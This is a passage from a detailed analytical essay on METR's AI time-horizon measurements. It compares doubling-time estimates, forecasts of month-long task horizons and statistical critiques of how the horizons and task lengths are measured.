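Later estimates of the doubling time have mostly been shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by Ryan Greenblatt (August 2025), calculates separate doubling times for 2024 and 2025. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by the statistician Jonas Moss (2026), re-estimates the trend from the results on individual tasks. METR's update of November 2026 reportedly puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

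| Source | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Kwa and colleagues, possible speed-up | 2024 to early 2025 | 3–5 months | 5- to 16-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 6.1 months | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | 6.5-fold |
| Moss | METR's revised data, up to GPT-5.2 | 4.3 months (3.7–5.1) | 6.9-fold |
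| METR, November 2026 | Public models up to late 2026 | 3.6 months (2.1–4.9) | 10-fold |

The 95% interval for the November estimate is 2.1 to 4.9 months, which means growth of anywhere from 5-fold to 52-fold a year.

No consistent set of time horizon measurements runs from 2019 to the present, because METR changed its mix of tasks in January 2026 and did not re-estimate the models from before 2023 (METR, 2026). Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people is a smaller problem for the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

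The most recent points are also the least certain. In May 2026, when METR published its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that measurement is getting harder.

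If the leading horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, month-long tasks were 3.4 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models reach them in about April 2027. A doubling time of 4.9 months gives late summer 2027, and at 2.1 months models would have reached them in November 2026. Even the original seven-month doubling time gives spring 2028, which is earlier than the whole range in the March 2025 paper because the starting horizon is now longer.

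### One line or two

METR mentioned a possible change of pace in March 2025, before most of the relevant models existed, so the later models are a fairer test of the idea than the ones that suggested it. The next table starts both lines from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon and compares them with the horizons METR measured for six later models, in hours and minutes.

| Model | Release | 7-month line | 4-month line | Measured |
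|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 0:59 | 1:07 | 1:32 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1:18 | 1:48 | 1:50 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1:25 | 2:07 | 2:17 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2:00 | 3:50 | 2:42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2:02 | 3:57 | 4:50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2:34 | 5:59 | about 12:00 |

The seven-month line is too low for all six models. The four-month line is 42% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, too low by half for Opus 4.6 and too low by less than 30% for the other four. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the revised tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the last row deserves less weight than the others. All six models also set records, and selecting record-setters favours measurements that came out high by luck, but that luck would have to be very consistent to explain why the seven-month line is too low for every model.

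Shorter comparisons are nearly useless. The horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 1.9 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, then one every 6.5 months from o3 to GPT-5. Someone who compared only o3 and GPT-5 in August 2025 would have concluded that the old trend was back.

One blogger used BIC to compare two fits to METR's record-setting models, a single line and two segments joined at a bend. The two segments scored better. They still generally did better when the blogger repeated the comparison a few thousand times, each time removing a random fifth of the models. The median date of the bend was late April 2024, and in half the runs it fell between late February and early May of that year. In one run in twenty it fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

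Removing models at random tests whether the result depends on a few of them. It doesn't show how often a search for the best bend would find one in data that had none. Measuring that would require simulations like those Jaffe and Sherburn ran for *TasteVal*. The four-month line's success on later models is better evidence for a bend.

The bend comes before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out earlier and already lie on the faster segment. Reasoning models could still explain the bend, because two joined segments cannot represent a jump. If these models started from a higher level and also improved faster, their line, extended backwards, would meet the old one before the first of them appeared. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models allow for a jump, and Epoch AI found that they predicted METR's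 horizons best of the eight curves it tested.

Task horizons have not shown a comparable acceleration for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks and found that this horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two doubling times are not directly comparable, but the gap fits the view that reasoning accounts for much of the recent rapid growth.

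METR researcher Joel Becker is sceptical that reinforcement learning explains the bend. Becker's *Straight lines on graphs* offers three other explanations:

- The tasks that METR can score cheaply increasingly resemble the ones that developers can train on cheaply. Measured progress is then real, but it covers a narrower share of useful work each year.
- The hardest tasks in METR's set may favour AI systems for incidental reasons. On some, a model can run the scoring program as often as it likes while it works.
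- The bend may be luck. With about 20 effective data points, analysts cannot reliably tell a change of trend from a noisy continuation, though Becker adds that this becomes less plausible as data accumulate.

Given the table above, luck is now a poor explanation, though it was a good one in March 2025. Becker's first explanation is harder to dismiss, and it accepts the faster trend for software. Becker thinks reinforcement learning has sped up progress on the kind of tasks METR measures. Under this explanation, a broader set of tasks would show a shallower slope.

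Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), on its own cybersecurity tasks, give some support for a wider speed-up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin. But programs can check the answers to many security tasks too, so these results can't distinguish general progress from progress on tasks developers can train for.

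Measuring tasks by their length might also change the slope of the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so horizons should grow quickly in that range and more slowly beyond it. The leading models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024 and their horizons' growth did not slow, so this effect would, if anything, have hidden some of the acceleration.

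Becker argues more broadly for extrapolating at a constant rate, whatever that rate is. In his experience, people come to trust straight lines because the lines keep proving more accurate than their own guesses, and rarely because of an argument. He also expects different abilities to improve at similar speeds from very different starting levels. Most of this is compatible with a trend line whose slope changed recently. The practical disagreement is over how many years of data should set the slope, and forecasts that relied on the older data have done badly.

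### Growth that keeps accelerating

Some forecasters think the doubling time itself is shrinking. The best-known example is the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The model gave much of its weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

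*T* (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 10*T* (1 − 0.9^*n*).

However large *n* becomes, the total stays below 10*T*. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

The blogger titotal criticized this curve at length in June 2025. Because the date of the explosion depends only on *T* and the 10%, the model's starting level hardly affects the forecast. Ten doublings take 29 months and twenty take about 40, so models that start with a task horizon a thousand times shorter reach the same point only 10 months later. If every doubling took 4.5 months, they would reach it 45 months later. titotal argued that the forecast included too little justification for a shape that affects the result so much, when several others fitted the same few points. titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not match the curves in the model.

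Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the corrections but defended the assumption that doubling times shorten. Lifland argued that if an AI could do everything a person can do, at any length, its time horizon would be infinite, and a constant doubling time would never reach that. Lifland also argued that going from month-long to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

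Forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, makes that argument more concretely in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), pointing out that few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide between people, but a month-long project splits fairly easily into parts, and a project that takes years nearly always does. If models could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them, some acting as managers, might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

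This is a good reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show when. Tasks could start to divide cleanly into smaller ones at a horizon of 80 hours or several thousand.

The early results did not fit the published curve. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability as 25 minutes. A reader in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the *AI 2027* graph showed four hours for the end of that year, and correctly doubted that any model would reach that. In the discussion under Moss's analysis, a METR researcher gives 42 minutes for the last model in the data, probably Claude Opus 4.5, so the curve was nearly six times too high.

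Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the curve with the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give their own models. At 80% reliability, the curve was 111 and 114 times the horizons in the two companies' data. Most of such a gap could come from the difference between tidy test tasks and real research, which affects the level of the line. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This finding is relevant to the slope, but it covers only four months.

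METR found that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, *h* = *c* / (*t*₀ − *t*), which becomes infinite at the date *t*₀. But a hyperbola accelerates extremely fast. Each doubling of *h* halves the time remaining before *t*₀, so it takes half as long as the previous doubling. In *AI 2027*, each doubling takes 90% as long as the previous one. The hyperbola's poorer fit is therefore only weak evidence against gentler acceleration.

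Moss also fitted a curve that explodes at an unknown date. The estimated date stayed close to the one he had assumed before looking at the data, so an explosion date estimated from METR's measurements mostly reflects an assumption.

### Growth that levels off

Horizon growth must eventually slow if it depends on inputs such as computing power, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argued in February 2026 that this could happen soon. Its model treats capability as a product of technologies, each of which follows an S-curve. Progress came first from larger models and more data, then from training models to reason as those gains faded. Overall capability can look exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving. A forecaster who extends the line is therefore assuming further breakthroughs, even if the chart doesn't show that assumption.

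The paper first fits a single S-curve to METR's horizons. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, falls on 6 June 2025. This implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. Based on METR's figures of 92 minutes for o3 in April and 110 for Grok 4 in July, the curve is at about 105 minutes on that date, so the ceiling is about three and a half hours.

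Models had passed it before the paper appeared. In December 2025, METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers. The paper's data stop at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days before Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of METR's interval is 5.3 hours.

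The curve had seemed to fit its data well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. But the paper measured these errors in minutes rather than logarithms, so the newest models dominate the error because their horizons are longest. An S-curve with that inflection point and ceiling gives GPT-4 a horizon of roughly 15 seconds, where METR measured about five minutes. That is an error of more than four doublings, but in minutes it is no worse than a 3% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

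METR objects to fitting S-curves because the early part of one looks just like an exponential. Until growth visibly slows, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The paper's second model separates reasoning from the rest:

*h* = *γ*₁ × *b* × (1 + *γ*₂*r*),

where *b* is the capability of the base model, *r* is the contribution of reasoning (zero for models without it), and both follow S-curves over time. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens.

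That date has passed, so the forecast can be roughly checked. A seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes reaches about four hours in July 2026. By then, reasoning is near its inflection point, so its factor can at most double, and the base is long past its inflection point, which suggests a ceiling of roughly eight hours. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in February, though the interval includes eight. The steady yearly doubling that Redwood Research reports without written reasoning also fits badly with a base that had begun to level off in 2024.

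The paper's mathematical argument also doesn't account for the speed-up in METR's data. The paper proves that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially and then levels off. Growth in this simplified version can slow down but never speed up, because the logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downwards, and so does any sum of such logarithms. The fitted model can produce a speed-up only because of the 1 in the brackets, which lets reasoning's contribution start at zero and add to growth as it arrives.

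The paper presents its forecast as a plausible alternative and accepts that exponential growth may continue. Task horizons have passed or nearly passed the specific ceilings it predicted. This doesn't refute its argument about breakthroughs, because a new technology could have arrived in time to replace the fading one.

*METR Time Horizons* makes the milder prediction that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' spending on computing power. The doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which shows no such slowdown yet.

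### Four curves that fit equally well

Moss fitted several of these shapes using the same statistical model. METR first estimates each AI model's horizon, then fits a line to the horizons as if they were exact. Moss instead estimated everything together, using item response theory. In this approach, a task's difficulty is the sum of a part that rises with the logarithm of the human time and a random part, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Each AI model's ability follows a curve over time.

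Moss tried four curves for ability over time: a straight line (which makes the horizon grow exponentially), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. He compared them by how well each predicts a result left out of the fit. The scores differed by about six points at most, too little to choose between the curves, but the forecasts differed by years. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals.

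| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The AI Futures Project uses a task horizon of 125 years as a threshold for an AI that could automate coding. The month in the table seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months from Claude Opus 4.5, it would reach 167 hours a year earlier, in autumn 2027.

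Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were right, so none of them covers the uncertainty about the curve's shape. For the 125-year threshold, switching between a straight line and a quadratic moves the average date by two and a half years. The intervals are also too narrow because, as Moss acknowledges, he treated the human times as known.

Requiring 80% reliability on a randomly chosen task delays the projected date of a one-month task horizon by about two years on the straight line, to October 2030. The delay is only 14 months on the quadratic, because its growth accelerates.

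A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a power law with slight acceleration would do best over the whole period. Moss then added the older models, which further narrowed the gap between the scores, to about three points. The older data also contain a visible bend that none of the smooth curves fits well. Moss did not test two straight segments, the shape with the best support from the later models.

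Leaving out one result at a time is also a weak test of a forecast. Other results from the same months remain in the data, so four curves that fit the past similarly will all predict the omitted result well. An expanding-window test is more demanding because it scores predictions only on later data. But METR's series is short, so even that test mostly scores forecasts a few months ahead.

### Two forecasts drawn from the line

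On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end, but Cotra set the median at 24 because growth might have sped up. The 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

To grow from five hours in late November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026, the task horizon would have to double every 5.8 months. To reach 40 hours, the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast, it would have to double every 4.4 months, the rate Greenblatt had already calculated for 2025. The forecast therefore gave only a one-in-five chance that the horizon would grow faster in 2026 than in 2025.

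By 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate is imprecise, and Cotra relied more on the results behind it. Of 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

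Going from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December takes a doubling every three and a half months, close to the November estimate. But the higher starting point alone would have made the January median too low, since even the old seven-month doubling time gives about 35 hours by the end of December.

The second forecast extends much further, to the end of 2030. It comes from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the economics paper that fitted its line to the ten models with "gpt" in their names. Points far from the average date have the most influence on a fitted slope, so in a sample of ten, GPT-2, from 2019, strongly affects the result. The sample also has too few models after 2024 to estimate the recent rate separately.

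The choice of doubling time greatly changes a five-year forecast. Starting from Opus 4.5's task horizon of five hours, a seven-month doubling time gives about 2,100 hours at the end of 2030, or roughly a year of full-time work. A 4.3-month doubling time gives nearly 50 years of full-time work, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives more than 300 years.

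## Task horizons as measurements: what each point contains

Each point on METR's chart is an estimate from a curve fitted to one model's results on a couple of hundred tasks. Some errors in these estimates move every point by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Others grow with the length of the tasks, so they mostly affect the newest models and change the doubling time.

### How METR computes a horizon

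METR's set has had 228 tasks since a revision in January 2026. Of these, 66 take people only seconds; 157 come from HCAST, a collection of mainly software tasks; and 5 are open-ended machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without usable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.

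Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. METR fits the logistic curve from the previous section, in which the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the task's length. Tasks in the same family resemble one another, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. For example, a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

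The curve has two parameters, the 50% horizon *h* and the steepness *β*. In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, so *β* is about 0.6. The table shows the success rates on that curve.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
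|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

None of these tasks is longer than about 30 hours, and at that length the curve still predicts success more than a third of the time. The data can't show where Opus 4.6's success rate approaches zero, so the 12-hour figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues did not have this problem in March 2025, when they reported that the leading models passed almost every task under four minutes and fewer than one in ten of those over about four hours.

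Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, explains in a January 2026 note for METR that a 12-hour horizon refers to the human labour a model can replace, not to how long the model works alone, and that models usually finish much faster than people. He also warns against reading the points too precisely. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Kwa says he has no idea whether its true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

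### Whether difficulty rises steadily with length

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The simpler of Nguyen and Fithian's two alternatives is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time and *α* is the AI model's ability. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it can bend but never fall. All 26 models share the same *f* and the same *β*. If *f* is a straight line, the formula becomes METR's curve with one steepness for every model.

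The other version adds random variation in difficulty between task families and between single tasks, and allows for a model's repeated attempts at the same task tending to have the same result. If attempts were independent, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts at about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide far less information than single attempts at eight tasks.

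The fitted *f* is close to a straight line except for a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time outside the flat stretch and by a tenth of a unit inside it, while ability rises by one unit every seven months. The horizon then goes from 2 to 30 minutes in under three months, whereas it would take 27 months if difficulty rose by one unit per doubling throughout.

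To compare the curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each curve to four of them and predicted results on the fifth. Keeping each family in one group prevents a curve from scoring well just because it was fitted to near-copies of the test tasks. Two of their four scores evaluate the predicted probabilities. The other two evaluate the 50% and 80% horizons directly, penalizing every failure on a task shorter than the horizon and every success on a longer one. For the 80% horizon, the penalty for a failure is four times as large as the penalty for a success.

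Both spline versions beat the straight line in all 12 comparisons, which covered three ways of weighting the tasks. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes the middle of METR's chart much more than its end.

Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" and say they "do not challenge it here". Their formulas do not include release dates. When they rescaled the abilities *α* to fit METR's chart, the two matched with an R² of 0.996. Their corrected horizons match the chart less well. METR's points may therefore measure general ability on software tasks better than they measure task length.

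The bigger problem for forecasts is that nobody knows the shape of *f* beyond 30 hours. Predicting when models will reach month-long tasks means assuming that difficulty keeps rising with length at the same rate, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises with length would speed up the measured trend, and a stretch where it rises steeply would slow the trend down, even if ability improved at a constant pace. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) extends his objection about the ECI's unit to every measure of AI capability.

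### The change of tasks in January 2026

For Time Horizon 1.1, its revised set of measurements, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the wording or human completion time of 53 others, usually because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software, which affected the results much less than the task changes did.

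These changes shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. The old rate gives 21-fold growth over two years, and the new rate gives 48-fold growth.

| Model | Old tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
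| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the revised tasks, the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which makes the trend line steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the revised ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The steeper line is a composition effect caused by the change in tasks, since the models had not changed.

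The two doubling times also come from different sets of models. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some and others were far from the frontier. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, with the old measurements used for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

A small number of tasks can also determine a model's place on the chart. In *how to game the metr plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that the conclusion of exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data. This is a good defence of the long-run slope, but a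 weaker one of a slope estimated from a year or two of releases.

Barry found a similar effect when he left out the 34 tasks that METR has published. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. The main cause was four RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate and that the difference shows how much a few tasks can matter.

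### How long the tasks take people

Figures for how long tasks take people are noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Expert estimates are most common for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. METR has timed successful attempts for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

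The timings are also biased. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the people METR timed could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and they mostly had to stop after eight hours. METR averaged only the successful attempts. Suppose three people would need 4, 6 and 12 hours for a task. The third runs out of time, and the recorded length is 4.9 hours (the geometric mean of 4 and 6) instead of 6.6. Kwa defends leaving out the failures on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

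In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, the doubling time barely changed, but the horizons changed a lot. Counting failed attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time is so stable because a constant percentage error in task lengths shifts the logarithm of every horizon by the same amount, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Even an error that grows with task length has only a modest effect over the full range. Suppose METR's times are correct for one-second tasks but double the true time for tasks it lists at 30 hours, with the error growing steadily in between on a log scale. The range then covers 15.7 doublings instead of 16.7, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 7.4 months.

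Errors in task lengths distort a trend more when it is fitted only to the latest models. Random errors make the tasks with the longest recorded times look longer than they are, for the same reason that record-setting models tend to have lucky scores. To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose and extrapolated back to zero error. This correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon, the doubling time over the following year rises from 3.2 months to 3.9 with the correction.

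Barry considers the size of this correction very uncertain. When he added about as much error as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. A simpler check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. Correcting this bias would make the trend steeper. It has not been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check. Kwa reports a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could have led METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

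### The choice of curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry then tried about ten other reasonable curves to test how much the results depended on METR's choice of curve.

In one experiment, he altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

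The alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Nearly all the results stayed within METR's published intervals. Barry also tested the curves on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model performed best, and Nguyen and Fithian later used it as their baseline. Barry still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

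### Horizons at 80% reliability

Many uses of AI require a better than 50% chance of success, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. In the analysis described in the previous section, Moss argued that these horizons were about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty.

A model's chance of success on a typical task of a given length can differ from its chance on a randomly chosen one. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, and that half the tasks of that length are 3 logits easier than average and half are 3 logits harder. The model passes 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, or 58% overall. For it to pass 80% of randomly chosen tasks, the tasks would have to be much shorter. The two definitions agree at 50%, because the higher success rate on easier tasks offsets the lower rate on harder ones.

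For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Moss gets 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random tasks. He originally claimed that METR measures success on typical tasks. Kwa replied that METR's curve is already close to the "random task" definition, because the fit uses all the results at each length, from both easy and hard tasks. Moss withdrew his claim, though he still doubts that METR's method measures success on random tasks.

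Moss's method for random tasks gives the last AI model in the data a horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with 42 minutes under METR's method. Moss notes that this changes the level of the trend far more than its slope. Barry had built a similar statistical model that got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's horizons came out so short because Moss treated errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. If an expert estimates that a ten-hour task takes one hour, the AI's failure on it looks like evidence that one-hour tasks vary a lot in difficulty.

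METR cannot measure horizons at much higher reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks containing errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

The reliability standard can also change the doubling time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures horizon as the length of the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so this horizon is where the human and AI success curves cross. It doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

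The shapes of the two curves could explain the whole difference. When their slopes are similar, a small improvement in the AI model moves the crossing point a long way. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the AI curve and neither slope changes, a 6.8-month doubling time for the 50% horizon becomes 1.9 months for the crossing point. The faster trend is therefore sensitive to METR's data on human failures, which include people who gave up.

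### Other kinds of tasks

METR's chart covers mainly software and research. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied a similar method to nine benchmarks and found doubling times from less than three months to well over a year. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. Horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. If both kinds of horizon double every four months, the horizons for screen-based tasks lag about two years behind.

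For some tasks, length is a poor measure of difficulty. Kwa and Cheng found that it hardly predicted whether models could answer questions about videos. According to Kwa, OpenAI found no relation between the price of freelance programming jobs and its models' success on them, though price should be a fair guide to the hours involved. When length predicts success poorly, the success curve is nearly flat, so a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a lot. At a steepness of 0.1, raising the success rate at every length from about 50% to 55% makes the horizon seven times as long. At a steepness of 1, the same improvement makes it about 20% longer.

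Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), objects that the software tasks are unrealistic. Kwa concedes much of this, noting that the tasks are self-contained and well defined, require no knowledge of an existing codebase, and involve no back-and-forth with a person. He adds that developers can train models on any task a program can grade, so METR would need to make its tasks more realistic than the developers' training tasks to avoid overestimating real-world performance. If METR's tasks and the training tasks are growing more alike, as Becker suggests, this bias would affect the slope of the trend as well as its level.

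METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

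METR found some progress on evaluation design, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But these grades only rank the models, so forecasters cannot calculate a doubling time from them to compare with the one for software. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A forecaster who applies the software trend to research as a whole therefore assumes that judgement improves at the same rate, and does not yet have a measured trend to check this against.

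### Internal data from OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure success on the work their own staff hand to models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

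Naam compares both the *AI 2027* curve and extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He converted the leading models' ECI scores to METR's scale and estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon he derives from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one he derives from Google's (about 9 minutes). For the models that the two companies' data cover, the same conversion gave ratios of 33 and 41.

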